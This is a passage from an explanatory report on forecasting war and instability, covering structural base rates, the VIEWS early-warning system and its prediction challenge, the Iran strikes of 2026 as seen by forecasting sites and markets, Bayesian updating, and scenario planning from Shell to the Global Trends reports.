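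Theories also disagree about how slower Chinese growth would affect the risk of war. Under power transition theory, it postpones the danger. Hal Brands and Michael Beckley argue instead in *Danger Zone* (2022) that a rising power is most dangerous when its growth stalls and its leaders think they must act before their chance passes. The same slowdown would therefore lead one forecaster to lower the estimated risk for the 2030s and another to raise it. Until there is better evidence for one theory over the other, a shift in power is a reason to rate a pair of countries as more likely to fight than the average pair of great powers, but only a weak reason to expect war in one decade rather than another.

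### Using structural factors in a forecast

A hypothetical country is stable in 2026 but belongs to the riskiest fifth in the model of Goldstone and colleagues. A forecaster wants to estimate its chance of instability, by the model's definition, before the end of 2051.

1. **Start with the base rate.** From 1995 to 2004, the average stable country had a 1.7% annual risk. Over 25 years, that gives a cumulative risk of 35%.
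2. **Use the ranking to move it.** Countries in the riskiest fifth had a 7% annual risk. But applying 7% to all 25 years would give 84%, which assumes that the country stays in the top group throughout and that the causes of instability don't change.
3. **Let the adjustment fade.** With 7% for the first five years and 3% for the other 20, the cumulative risk is 62%. A country outside the riskiest fifth might have 0.3% for five years and 1% after that, which gives 19%. The ranking still makes a large difference after 25 years.
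4. **Widen the range.** If the annual risks were 4% and then 1.5%, the answer would be 40%. At 10% and then 4%, it would be 74%. A range of 40% to 75% is more defensible than 62% alone, given how much the accuracy of these models has varied.
5. **Repeat the exercise every few years.** A coup, a new constitution or a war next door can move the country to a different group, and a fresh ranking will show it.
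6. **Don't name a year.** With the risks in step 3, the chance that instability begins in 2041 in particular is only 1.6%, although the chance that it begins at some point before 2052 is well over half.

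## Forecasting the next days, months and years

Knowing that a country has a 40% to 75% chance of instability by 2051 doesn't help an aid agency decide where to store food this spring. The agency needs current information about conditions that change from week to week.

### Signals that change quickly

Last month's violence is usually the best single predictor of next month's. Chadefaux and Schincariol (2025), in *Endogenous conflict and the limits of predictive optimization*, explain this partly by retaliation, since one attack tends to provoke another, and partly by logistics. Armed groups have to recruit, resupply and plan, so violence comes in bursts that often last two to five months before fading. Death counts also reflect events that outsiders struggle to measure, such as a ceasefire breaking down. But they are almost no help in forecasting violence in a country where nobody has yet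 died in fighting.

News reports can show tension before the first deaths. Some researchers measure how much of a country's news is about subjects such as protest or the army. Others use software that turns each report into a record of who did what to whom, and when. *Catching the trigger*, a study of conflict between states, describes such records as suited to tracking short-term changes, which structural factors don't capture.

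Troop movements are stronger evidence than leaders' statements because they cost money, which makes them harder to fake, though a government may also move troops to win concessions without fighting. Leaders have reasons to bluff, but a public threat means more if backing down would embarrass the leader who made it. Oil, bond and currency prices respond to news within minutes, but traders mostly read the same reports as everyone else, and oil prices can also rise for unrelated reasons such as a refinery fire.

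Some of these signals stay useful for longer than others. An embassy evacuation is a warning about the next few days and means little if nothing has happened a month later. A rise in killings is informative for several months, and a recent civil war raises the risk of another for years.

### How VIEWS makes a forecast

The Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), a joint project of PRIO and Uppsala University, publishes forecasts of deaths in state-based conflict for each of the next 36 months. According to PRIO's *VIEWS*, it covers both countries and squares of land about 55 kilometres across in Africa and the Middle East. Its monthly forecasts for Africa began in July 2018. ViEWS's *Forecasting fatalities* (2022) describes the version that moved from forecasting whether a conflict would occur to forecasting how many people would die:

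1. **Count past deaths.** The researchers add up the deaths in the Uppsala data for each country and each square, month by month.
2. **Add other facts.** These include protests, geography, the economy and political institutions, as well as the history of violence in the same place.
3. **Train many models.** The 2022 version had 48 at the country level, which combined nine sets of facts with different algorithms. The team built more than it needed so that it could see which facts and which algorithms helped.
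4. **Combine them.** Different models make different mistakes, which partly cancel out in an average. Hegre, Bell and colleagues (2020), in *ViEWS2020*, had already introduced a better way of choosing how much weight each model gets. The team then adjusts the combined forecasts for calibration.
5. **Repeat every month.** New data replace old forecasts, so each month comes into range three years ahead and gets a fresh forecast every month until it arrives.

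Deaths are hard to forecast because most monthly totals are zero and a few are very large. From 1990 to 2020, 87.5% of monthly totals for countries and 99.6% of those for squares were zero. Among the 8,700 country totals above zero, the median was 28 deaths and the mean was 173, and 87 totals were above 2,500.

A single number is a poor forecast because very different risks can have the same average. A place with a 99% chance of no deaths and a 1% chance of 120 has an average of 1.2 deaths, and so does a place with a 40% chance of none and a 60% chance of two. The first might need a peace mission and the second might need nothing, but a forecast giving only the average would be the same for both. For this reason, Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2025) argue in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* for forecasting the whole range of possible death tolls, with a probability for each.

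### The 2023/24 prediction challenge

VIEWS ran a competition in 2020 in which teams forecast changes in death tolls. Most entries did worse than a rule that always predicted no change. For the second contest, 13 teams submitted 24 sets of forecasts in June 2024. These forecasts covered each month from July 2024 to June 2025 and used data up to April 2024, so they looked 3 to 14 months ahead. The teams also forecast each year from 2018 to 2023, as if they were making each forecast the previous October.

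The organisers scored the entries mainly by the *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS), which extends the Brier score from yes-or-no events to numbers. For each possible death toll, the score takes the forecast probability that the true toll is no higher, subtracts 1 if that proved true or 0 if not, and squares the result. The CRPS is the sum of these squares, and lower scores are better.

Suppose one forecaster gives a 90% chance of no deaths and a 10% chance of 101. Another gives a 50% chance of no deaths and a 50% chance of 120. If nobody dies, the first scores 1 and the second 30, where lower is better. If 101 people die, the first scores 82 and the second still scores 30. The first forecaster does better on average unless the chance of 101 deaths is above 36%.

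The organisers also scored several simple rules for comparison. One always predicted zero deaths, and another predicted that the last recorded toll would continue. Others treated past tolls as the range of possible future ones, using the last 12 months in the same place, the last 12 months there and in the neighbouring squares, or random months from the past 20 years.

*Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues, 2026) describes the entry that ranked first for squares in the contest's real future year. The entry first estimates the chance that anyone will die in a square, then the range of likely death tolls if someone does. The table compares the entry's main version with the best simple rule in each of the six earlier years.

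| Year | Best simple rule (CRPS) | Main model (CRPS) | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0.144 | 0.130 | 9.9% |
| 2019 | 0.107 | 0.101 | 5.4% |
| 2020 | 0.123 | 0.118 | 4.1% |
| 2021 | 0.928 | 0.925 | 0.4% |
| 2022 | 1.131 | 1.127 | 0.3% |
| 2023 | 0.223 | 0.215 | 3.9% |

The margins nearly disappear in 2021 and 2022, when far more people died. Fighting in Ethiopia's Tigray region killed huge numbers of people in a few squares, and every forecast missed the largest tolls by about the same amount. In the average, those errors far outweighed the errors in the other 13,000 or so squares.

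The organisers also used a version of the logarithmic score, which is less sensitive to a few enormous tolls. It sorts tolls into 11 ranges, from zero to more than 1,000, and is based on the probability the forecast gave to the correct range. The model beat the best simple rule on this score by 26% to 31% in every year. The winning entry was therefore clearly better than the simple rule at judging where people would die, but hardly better at predicting the size of a catastrophe.

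Like other systems, the model predicted where violence would occur better than when. In one square in Cameroon, near the Nigerian border, it gave more than a 99% chance of no deaths in months when many people died. It also had less training data at longer horizons. To forecast 14 months ahead from October 2017, it could use only starting points up to August 2016, because the outcomes for later ones were not yet known.

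### How accuracy falls from month to month

HydraNet, a neural network first developed by von der Maase, predicts next month's map of deaths using only maps of deaths from past months. It then uses that forecast as input to predict the following month, and continues this way for 36 months, so an early mistake affects every later forecast.

Von der Maase compared it with the 2020 version of VIEWS and a no-change rule, using state-based violence in Africa from 2016 to 2018. *Average precision* summarises what share of warnings come true as a forecaster works down a list of squares ranked from most to least risky. Random guessing would score about 0.005.

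| Forecast | Average precision | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.007 |
| VIEWS, 2020 version | 0.27 | 0.92 | 0.005 |
| HydraNet | 0.30 | 0.91 | 0.009 |

HydraNet had the best average precision, which is unsurprising because von der Maase designed it mainly for that measure. Its Brier score was worse than that of the no-change rule. VIEWS had the best AUC and Brier score.

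HydraNet's average precision for state-based violence fell from about 0.6 at the start to below 0.25 after three years, and its errors rose sharply after the first year. The AUC fell much less, because most squares stay peaceful and are easy to predict. For fighting between armed groups with no government involved, average precision fell from about 0.3 to below 0.15 after the first 12 months. The scores for deliberate killings of civilians fluctuated with no clear trend. The 2020 VIEWS models declined in a similar way, which suggests that the data are partly responsible.

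The test doesn't show exactly how fast accuracy decays. HydraNet made all 36 forecasts from a single starting date, so the 36-month score comes from one month, December 2018. If that month was unusually hard to forecast, the decline looks steeper than it is. Repeating the test from many starting dates would separate the effect of a longer horizon from the difficulty of a particular month.

*The geometry of conflict* (2026) tests ShapeFinder, a method that finds past sequences of deaths shaped like the current one and averages what came next. The tests use six-month windows because three months may be too short for a useful warning and 12 months is probably too long for reliable forecasts of this kind.

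### Does extra information help?

Chadefaux and Schincariol tested how much structural factors improve conflict forecasts based on a country's recent record of violence. They forecast each month from 2018 to 2024, one month ahead, for about 50 countries with at least 50 months of deadly conflict. They used random forests with three different sets of inputs.

| Inputs | Average error |
|---|---|
| Deaths in each of the last six months and over the past year | 0.572 |
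| The same, plus income, population, type of government and ethnic make-up | 0.571 |
| The structural factors and the past year's deaths only | 0.742 |

The errors are on a logarithmic scale, so an error of 0.57 means a typical forecast was too high or too low by a factor of about 1.8. Adding the structural factors cut the error by 0.2%, which is too small to distinguish from chance. Leaving out the monthly deaths raised the error by 30%, and even then the most useful input was the past year's death toll. Results at three and six months were similar.

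In an earlier study of conflict between states, *What can we Learn from Predictive Modeling?*, the best model used only the past pattern of conflict among countries. Adding other variables usually made the forecasts worse, because the model fitted chance features of the old data.

Chadefaux and Schincariol conclude that a simple model of recent violence should be the default for short-range forecasts. There is strong evidence that recent violence is the most valuable input, but weaker evidence that simple methods are enough. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025) reports that an elaborate neural network was substantially more accurate than VIEWS and several standard methods at horizons from 1 to 12 months, especially for small areas. It too found that the persistence of violence and its spread from neighbouring places mattered most, and that slow-moving structural factors added little. HydraNet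 fits the same pattern, since it is a very complex model whose only input is past deaths.

Some of the disagreement comes from the unit of analysis. A country total doesn't show where the fighting is, so a simple rule uses most of the information in it. A map divided into thousands of squares also contains patterns in how fighting spreads from one place to the next, which a more complex method can learn.

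### Continuing wars and new ones

Predicting that a war will continue is much easier than predicting that one will start. Suppose 30 of 200 countries are at war this month. Each of them has a 95% chance of still being at war next month, and each of the other 170 has a 0.5% chance of entering a new war. A rule that predicts no change will misclassify an average of 2.4 countries and identify 97% of those at war next month. Its AUC will be 0.98. But it will never predict a new war, and a government that hopes to prevent wars needs warning of new ones.

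In *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention* (2022), the economists Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh call forecasting outbreaks in previously peaceful countries the hard problem of conflict prediction. These outbreaks are so rare that a model has few examples to learn from, and a country close to conflict can have the same record of zero deaths as one at little risk. Chadefaux and Schincariol acknowledge that their models are weakest at predicting such outbreaks. Their sample also left out most previously peaceful countries because it required at least 50 months with deaths.

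Knowing the causes of war doesn't solve the problem of forecasting it. *Introducing a global dataset on conflict forecasts and news topics* cites other work by Mueller and Rauh, which found that changes in the prices of a country's exports help very little in forecasting outbreaks, even though commodity prices are central to economists' research on why civil wars start.

Even weak forecasts of outbreaks can be useful. Mueller and Rauh combined theirs with a simple model in which a decision-maker weighs the cost of intervening early against the cost of a war. They found that acting on the warnings would save a great deal, even though many interventions would go to countries where no war was coming.

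### What news adds

Mueller and Rauh approach the hard problem by using software to reduce millions of newspaper articles to a small number of topics and track how the mix changes in each country. For the VIEWS challenge, their team used 15 topics drawn from more than six million articles, together with the history of violence, according to a preprint by Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2024).

Critics object that this mostly repeats what everyone can already see. If newspapers are full of stories about troops on a border, a reader doesn't need a model to notice the tension. Chadefaux and Schincariol add that newspapers often report events after they happen, so a model may seem to predict violence that the articles are already describing. Coverage also depends on which countries editors find interesting, and a small rebellion in a country with few foreign reporters may get hardly any.

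Defenders of news models reply that tension has to be compared across countries and over time. A reader may notice that relations between two countries are bad, but will struggle to say whether they are worse than in ten earlier crises that passed peacefully. Counting news stories about tension makes that comparison possible. Chadefaux himself reported in 2014 that, over the previous century, such stories had increased more than a year before wars between states and about six months before civil wars.

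The other reply is that topics cover calming subjects as well as alarming ones. In a 2018 study, Mueller and Rauh found that changes in a country's own mix of topics helped forecast the timing of conflict. These changes were particularly useful when risk rose in previously peaceful places, where a record of recent deaths gives no warning.

Chadefaux and Schincariol's test doesn't refute this, because it left out news and covered countries that already had plenty of violence. A fair test would add news to a model based on recent deaths and score it only on peaceful countries, using only articles published before each forecast. News probably adds little where people are already fighting, but it is one of the few fast signals available in peaceful countries.

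### Iran in January and February 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, eight months after American bombers struck Iranian nuclear sites. Forecasting websites had carried questions about a new attack since the start of the year.

Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site where anyone can contribute to the crowd forecast, opened the question *Will the US' national military forces attempt to execute a military strike* (2026) on 2 January. A "yes" required a strike by the American military on Iranian territory, airspace or waters before 26 December 2026. Cyberattacks and CIA strikes didn't count. A copy stored on 21 February shows a crowd forecast of 75%, up from about 62% a month earlier and almost unchanged over the previous week.

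The Metaculus question *Will the United States attack Iran before April 2026?* had a much closer deadline and attracted 402 forecasters. The site lists relevant reports and arguments and labels each as raising or lowering the likelihood of an attack.

| Date in 2026 | Event or report | Effect on the likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 28 January | Turkey plans a buffer zone in case Iran's government falls | Raises |
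| 28 January | Iran's president tells the Saudi crown prince that Iran is ready for a peace process | Lowers |
| 31 January | A news report compares the American build-up with that of June 2025 | Raises |
| 6 February | The United States imposes sanctions on traders of Iranian oil | Lowers |
| 26 February | Nuclear talks end without a deal | Raises |
| 28 February | The attack begins | |

Metaculus also lists rising oil prices, the weakness of Iran's government and an approaching Israeli election as factors that raise the likelihood, and regional powers' refusal to open their airspace as one that lowers it. The labels are debatable. Sanctions, for example, could mean that Washington preferred economic pressure to bombing, or that it was increasing every kind of pressure at once.

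The build-up was probably the best of these signals, because it was expensive and had come before the strikes of June 2025. The end of the talks removed the main alternative to force, but it came only two days before the attack, which left very little time to act on it.

#### What the 75% did and didn't show

The Good Judgment Open crowd was right that an attack was likely, and its 75% forecast had a Brier score of 0.06. But the forecast gave little information about timing.

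On 21 February, 308 days remained before the deadline. If the crowd had thought the daily risk was constant, its 75% forecast would have implied a risk of about 0.45% a day, with only a 3% chance of an attack within the next week and a 16% chance by the end of March. The crowd may well have expected most of the danger to come early, since a government can't keep a large force in place forever, but a single forecast for the whole year can't show that.

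Asking the same question with several deadlines would show how soon a conflict is likely to start. Suppose a crowd gives a conflict a 60% chance of starting by the end of March and a 75% chance by the end of the year. Most of the risk is then in the next few weeks, and an airline or an embassy should prepare at once. If the forecasts are 15% and 75%, there is more time. Forecasters comparing Metaculus with Good Judgment Open have to allow for the difference in deadlines before concluding that one crowd was more worried.

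### Updating on a signal

Forecasters can work out how far a signal should move a probability with Bayes' rule. It is easiest to use with *odds*, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The rule is:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is how often the signal appears before the event, divided by how often it appears when no event follows. The following example uses invented numbers.

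1. **Prior.** A forecaster gives a 15% chance that the United States will attack Iran within three months. The odds are 0.15/0.85, or 0.18.
2. **Signal.** A second aircraft carrier arrives in the region.
3. **Likelihood ratio.** The forecaster judges that this would happen before 60% of attacks, and in 15% of tense periods that end without one. The ratio is 60/15, or 4.
4. **New probability.** The new odds are 0.18 × 4, or 0.71. Dividing 0.71 by 1.71 gives 41%.

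If the carrier hadn't come, that would also have been evidence. It would stay away before 40% of attacks and in 85% of peaceful periods. That likelihood ratio of 0.47 would have lowered the forecast from 15% to about 8%.

The likelihood ratio depends as much on the false alarms as on the hits. If American presidents sent a second carrier in 60% of tense periods, whether or not they planned to attack, the ratio would be 1 and news of the deployment would not change the forecast. The forecaster should therefore look up how often past build-ups ended peacefully, because those are harder to remember than the ones that ended in war.

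A common mistake is to count the same evidence several times. If five newspapers report the same carrier, treating the reports as independent signals would multiply the odds by 4 five times and raise the forecast from 15% to over 99%. When a second signal really is new, such as the end of the talks, the forecaster has to estimate how much it raises the odds of an attack given that the carrier is already there.

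The same arithmetic shows how much the Good Judgment Open crowd learned from the month's news. If the risk had been spread evenly and no news had arrived, its 62% forecast would have fallen to about 59% over the month, because fewer days remained. Instead, it rose to 75%. The difference between 59% and 75% is a rise in the odds from 1.4 to 3, so the crowd treated the news as about twice as likely with an attack coming as without one. This is a fairly cautious response to a large military build-up.

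### Markets and inside knowledge

A prediction market turns such judgements into prices. On Polymarket, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. If a contract on a strike by 28 February costs 20 cents, traders collectively give the strike about a 20% chance. Someone who thinks the chance is 40% can expect to profit by buying, and the purchase pushes the price up.

Some Polymarket accounts bet on the exact date of the attack on Iran, which raised the suspicion that their owners knew the plan. A correct bet doesn't prove this, because when many people bet on many dates, somebody will pick the right one by luck. Large bets from new accounts that have never traded on anything else are more suspicious.

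Inside knowledge can make a market price more accurate, because someone who has seen the order knows an attack is planned, while ordinary traders can only weigh public evidence. But an insider earns most by buying quietly while the price is low, so the market may barely move until shortly before the attack. Insiders also know only what leaders have already decided, so they can't warn of decisions that are still months away.

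People reading the market face the same problem as an analyst watching troops. Suppose the risk of an attack in a given week is 3%, and a burst of large bets from new accounts appears before half of all attacks but also in 5% of quiet weeks. The likelihood ratio is 10, so a burst raises the chance of an attack to 24%. That is a serious warning, even though about three in four such bursts would be false alarms.

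The signal would probably get worse once governments started to rely on it. A state that wanted to frighten its rival could place the same bets cheaply. If that made bursts appear in 20% of quiet weeks, the ratio would fall to 2.5 and the new probability to 7%. Ordinary traders may also leave if they keep losing to insiders, and the price would then reflect fewer people's judgement of the public evidence. Insider bets might also warn a target that watches the market, which gives governments a strong reason to stop their own officials from betting.

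### Language models as forecasters

Language models can read the day's news and give probabilities for thousands of questions, which no team of people could do. *AI forecasting in 2026*, which synthesizes four quarterly contests between AI systems and professional forecasters along with several other analyses, found that the professionals were still ahead. It also describes Platt scaling, a simple way to improve a model's forecasts by adjusting its probabilities to match how often its past forecasts came true. In one study this improved the Brier score from 0.0999 to 0.0934.

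Researchers test these systems on questions that are still open, because a model's training data may include the outcomes of past wars. Metaculus tests all the major models this way and updates their ranking as the outcomes become known. ForecastBench compares models with superforecasters and the public, and generates some of its questions from ACLED, a database of political violence. Both mix conflict with many other subjects, so a high overall rank doesn't show that a model is good at forecasting war. A model could miss every outbreak of war in a peaceful country and still rank well because of its forecasts on inflation and elections.

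## Scenario planning and how to join it to probabilities

Forecasts of the next few months can help a navy decide when to move its ships, but not which ships to build, because a warship ordered in 2027 may still be in service in 2060. Scenario planning is a method for making decisions with such long-term effects. Planners check how a plan would fare in each of a few different futures.

Scenario planning grew out of nuclear strategy. After the Second World War, analysts at RAND, a think tank founded by the US Air Force, tried to calculate the best way to fight a nuclear war. Scoblic and Tetlock (2020) recount in *A Better Crystal Ball* that RAND's first model recommended a fleet of ageing bombers carrying no bombs, to overwhelm Soviet air defences. Analysts had no past nuclear war to check such advice against, so Herman Kahn, a physicist at RAND, wrote imaginary case histories for planners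 to learn from.

### What Shell's planners learned

The oil company Royal Dutch/Shell took up Kahn's idea around 1970. Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, describes how he and his colleagues first tried it in Shell's French company, where they were unsure how much natural gas would be available and whether France would open up its oil market. They combined two possible answers to each question to make four scenarios, but these only restated uncertainties that managers already recognized.

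Wack's team then studied what each oil-producing government would want. No country had both ample reserves and ample use for the money. Saudi Arabia, for example, would soon earn more than it could usefully spend, so it would gain by leaving oil in the ground. Meanwhile, world demand for Middle Eastern oil kept rising. Wack concluded that a sharp rise in prices was nearly certain and that only its timing and size were uncertain.

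In September 1972 the team showed Shell's directors two families of scenarios. In one, oil supply was disrupted in 1975, when an important price agreement was up for renegotiation. In the other, the world found enough oil, and the planners spelled out how much would have to go right for that to happen. The planners had foreseen the crisis, but it came about two years earlier than in their scenarios, in the autumn of 1973, when Arab producers imposed an embargo during a war with Israel.

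Shell's managers enjoyed the scenario presentations, but Wack found that no more than a third of the company's critical decision centres were acting on them. In 1973 he added two "phantom" scenarios, in which the disruption arrived 5 or 15 years late. Managers could use these to work out how much they would regret preparing for a crisis that came late.

Wack ran the programme, so he isn't a neutral judge of it. According to strategy+business, Shell often ignored its own scenarios, though they might have helped it avoid some very costly investments in the 1970s and 1980s. Harvard Business Review (2013) defends the method by arguing that it was never really about predicting the future. That defence is fair, but it means that the near miss of 1973 isn't the right test. A better test is whether scenarios improved Shell's decisions, but we can't know what Shell would have decided without them.

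### The method step by step

Peter Schwartz, who led Shell's scenario work in the 1980s, later set out the method in his book *The Art of the Long View*. Mind Tools summarises it in eight steps, which reduce to six:

1. **Name the decision.** Planners start with a choice that somebody has to make, such as where to build a naval base, and ask what would make it succeed or fail.
2. **Find what is already fixed.** Some of the forces behind success or failure will be the same in every future, so the scenarios can't differ over them.
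3. **Rank the rest.** Planners look for the two or three forces that matter most to the decision and are also the most uncertain.
4. **Build a few contrasting futures.** A common way is to take the extremes of two uncertainties and combine them into four futures. Wack later thought that the six scenarios of 1972 were far too many.
5. **Test the plan in each future.** A plan that looks good in only one of them is a gamble, and planners then ask how to adapt it.
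6. **Choose signposts.** These are events that would show early on which future is arriving.

Wack explains step 2 with the Ganges. If heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper river, anyone can predict that high water will reach Rishikesh in two days and Benares several days later, because the rain has already fallen. Many structural factors, such as the size of a country's adult population, are similarly predictable over decades.

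Scenario planners treat shocks such as coups, assassinations and embargoes as points where the future can branch. They don't try to predict when these shocks will happen, since distant dates can't be forecast. Wack compares an oil executive to a Filipino who builds a strong roof because typhoons are so frequent that the only uncertainty is when one will hit. A planner can likewise be confident that some shock will occur during a 20-year plan without knowing which year.

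The weak point of scenario planning is deciding which trends to treat as fixed and which to leave open. The National Intelligence Council brings together the views of American intelligence agencies. Its *Global Trends 2025* (2008) listed 1.2 billion more people by 2025 among its "relative certainties", and the real increase was about 1.4 billion, a small error for 17 years. Other trends are less dependable. CSIS's *Agency in an Age of Uncertainty* warns that trends "can slow down, speed up, or bend", and Poast points out that even population forecasts are notoriously difficult over several decades. It is therefore worth testing a plan against at least one future in which a supposedly fixed trend has changed direction.

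### The Global Trends reports

*Global Trends 2025* is part of the best-known public series of scenarios about world politics. The National Intelligence Council published seven editions between 1997 and 2021, each covering the next 13 to 19 years.

The 1997 edition made several flat predictions for 2010. One was that North Korea would become a normal state and tension on the peninsula would disappear, which, as the Atlantic Council points out, didn't happen. Another, according to The Monkey Cage's *Improving Intelligence Forecasting* (2012), was that Saddam Hussein would no longer rule Iraq. That came true because the analysts' own government, the United States, invaded in 2003.

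The 2004 edition, which looked ahead to 2020, is the easiest to check in detail. Defense One's *What US Intelligence Thought 2020 Would Look Like* (2020) reviewed it.

| Subject | What the analysts wrote in 2004 | What had happened by 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea | A crisis would come to a head, with missiles that could reach the United States | First nuclear test in 2006, first intercontinental missile test in 2017 |
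| China and the United States | Nationalism and American fear could make relations more antagonistic | A trade war and growing military rivalry |
| Russia | Poor health and a shrinking population would limit its role, and renewed control over former Soviet states was "improbable" | Russia seized Crimea and backed a war in eastern Ukraine |
| Jihadist groups | In one scenario, a fairly moderate young preacher proclaims a caliphate | Islamic State proclaimed one by force |
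| Taiwan | In one scenario, a declaration of independence leads to a military clash | Neither happened |

The analysts did well on slow developments that were already visible, such as North Korea's weapons programme and China's rise. They did badly on Russia, where they expected demographic and public-health problems to hold the country back and underestimated what a determined government might do despite them.

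The table also shows why scenarios are hard to score. Defense One put the Taiwan clash under "what they got wrong", the caliphate under "partially right", and a third scenario, with American groups calling themselves "America Firsters", under "what they got right". The analysts had offered all three as illustrations, not forecasts. Readers can make the scenarios look accurate or inaccurate by choosing which details to count.

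In the 2008 edition, the Council wrote that none of its scenarios was inevitable "or even necessarily likely". One scenario described India and China in conflict over vital resources. The two countries' soldiers did fight in 2020, but over their border, so the scenario was at best a loose match. Some statements outside the scenarios are easier to check. The Council expected China to have the world's second-largest economy by 2025, which it did, and named a pandemic as a possible shock 11 years before Covid-19.

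Friedman notes in *Assessing estimative accuracy* (2013) that American intelligence agencies grade how analysts write their reports and investigate famous failures, but have never systematically measured how accurate their estimates are. James Wirtz and Roger George write in *Assessing Futures Intelligence* (Political Science Quarterly, 2022) that scholars have neglected the question too.

The political scientist Michael Horowitz and Tetlock, who examined the series in 2012, wanted the Council to attach "explicit, testable, and accurate probabilities" to possible futures, as quoted in Duck of Minerva's *Can't stop thinking about tomorrow…* (2012). They also thought the exercise was worthwhile even if it barely improved anyone's knowledge of the future. They argue that it brings intelligence officers together with outsiders and makes policymakers think beyond the day's business, in a passage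 reproduced in Giddy Minds (2012). Officials preparing the *Quadrennial Intelligence Community Review 2009* (2009) adapted the series' scenarios for 2025 to ask which missions and capabilities the agencies would need.

#### What has happened since 2025

The series has ended. On 20 August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, announced a reorganisation of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI, 2025) that abolished the Strategic Futures Group, which wrote the reports. ODNI officials said in a fact sheet that the draft of the next edition broke professional standards to promote a political agenda. Former officials instead told *The New York Times* that some of its contents, especially on climate change, had become an obstacle to the administration's support for fossil fuels, according to Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report,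 breaking decades-old precedent*.

Gabbard also told IARPA, the research agency that sponsored the forecasting tournaments in which Tetlock's teams competed, to work on near-term problems instead of long-term concepts.

The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, which since 1973 had studied military competition 20 to 30 years ahead, went through something similar. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it closed on 13 March 2025 (Breaking Defense, *Hegseth orders disestablishing of Office of Net Assessment*, 2025), and a spokesman promised the same day to rebuild it (Bertuca, *Hegseth to restructure Office of Net Assessment*, 2025). Its present status is unclear. An encyclopaedia entry on Kris Yotam's wiki describes it as restored with a smaller budget, but a Department of Defense list from August 2026 puts Net Assessment under former and disestablished positions.

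Stares, who runs the yearly survey of conflicts to watch, calls the dismantling of American foresight offices shortsighted. Think tanks still publish long-range reports, such as the Atlantic Council's *Global Foresight 2036*, but they can't easily replace an office inside government, whose staff can see secret intelligence and take part in planning. GPPi's *Foresight Myths Debunked* (2025) adds that public reports on big trends give only a rough overview, and that an organisation needs more detail to prepare.

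### Three criticisms and the replies

#### Nobody can prove a scenario wrong

A planner who describes four futures, from triumph to collapse, can always say that one of them came close. Defenders reply that scenarios are for testing plans, and that one that never happens may still expose a weakness. That is true, but the method must then be judged by whether it improves plans. Scoblic and Tetlock report forecasters' complaint that there is no consistent evidence for its supposed benefits. Schoemaker and Phadnis (2025), in *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick*, argue that organisations get the full benefit only when they link scenarios to their other processes, which fits Wack's experience at Shell, where two-thirds of the company carried on as before.

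If planners write down their claims beforehand, people can check whether a set of scenarios failed. Events may fall outside every scenario, a force the planners called fixed may change, or a plan they judged safe in every scenario may collapse when events closely resemble one of them.

#### A detailed story feels likelier than it is

Adding details to a story often makes it more convincing, but can only make it less probable, because every detail is one more thing that has to come true. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called it the conjunction fallacy when people judge the more detailed story more likely. In 1982 they asked one group of professional forecasters for the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and another group for the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would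 suspend relations. The typical answers were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. The forecasters rated the longer story more than three times as likely, although an invasion is only one of the ways a suspension could happen.

In Scoblic and Tetlock's modern version, people may think a war with China that starts with a clash in the Taiwan Strait is likelier than a war with China from any cause. Suppose a scenario has five steps: two ships collide, China retaliates, Taiwan mobilises, China declares a blockade, and the United States sends warships. If we assume, for illustration, that each step has a 70% chance once the previous ones have happened, each step looks probable, but the whole scenario has only a 17% chance (0.7⁵).

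The remedy is to assign probabilities to broad outcomes, such as "a blockade by 2045", and to use the detailed story only as an example of how that outcome could happen.

Planners can also use the same arithmetic to show that a comforting scenario is unlikely. One of Wack's scenarios avoided an oil crisis only if three "miracles" all happened. One miracle required every oil region to yield enough new reserves, and Shell's own staff gave each region only a 30% chance. If there had been five independent regions, the chance that all would succeed would have been about 0.2%. Laying out these conditions persuaded Shell's directors that the crisis-free scenario was far-fetched.

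#### Planners return to familiar dangers

Horowitz and Tetlock wrote that the Global Trends reports tend to treat "the conventional wisdom of the present as the blueprint for the future" (quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The World of 2030*). An early edition discussed terrorist attacks on American military and diplomatic sites abroad but mentioned neither al-Qaida nor an attack on American soil (The Washington Times, 2012).

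*What we got wrong*, a review by the European Union's security institute (EUISS), traces such errors to several habits. One is assuming that present trends will continue. In 2000 American analysts expected Russia's decline to continue, partly because the US government had lost many of its Russia specialists after the Cold War. Another is wishful thinking. In 2012, two years before Russia seized Crimea, a report for the European Union asserted that the spread of human rights was gradually making it less legitimate to use force for national interests.

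The usual remedy for shared assumptions is to consult more outsiders. The National Intelligence Council held seminars on five continents for its 2004 Global Trends report, and its analysts still got Russia wrong. Wider consultation may help, but people in many countries can share the same assumption. Wack challenged assumptions more directly. He always included a "surprise-free" scenario that matched what managers already believed, and then showed them what would have to happen for it to come true.

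### Joining scenarios to short-range questions

Scoblic, a writer on national security, and Tetlock think scenario planners and forecasters have opposite problems. Scenarios describe more futures than a government can prepare for at once, while a forecasting question precise enough to score covers only a small part of what policymakers want to know. Scoblic and Tetlock propose connecting each scenario to a cluster of short-range questions whose answers would differ depending on which scenario was unfolding.

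They use four scenarios for China in 2050 that RAND published in 2020, called "Triumphant", "Ascendant", "Stagnant" and "Imploding". For the triumphant future, they suggest asking whether China would control Itu Aba, an island that Taiwan holds in the South China Sea, at the end of 2020. They also suggest asking whether China's economy would grow by more than 10% in 2023, and when Chinese state television would have more weekly viewers in Africa than Voice of America.

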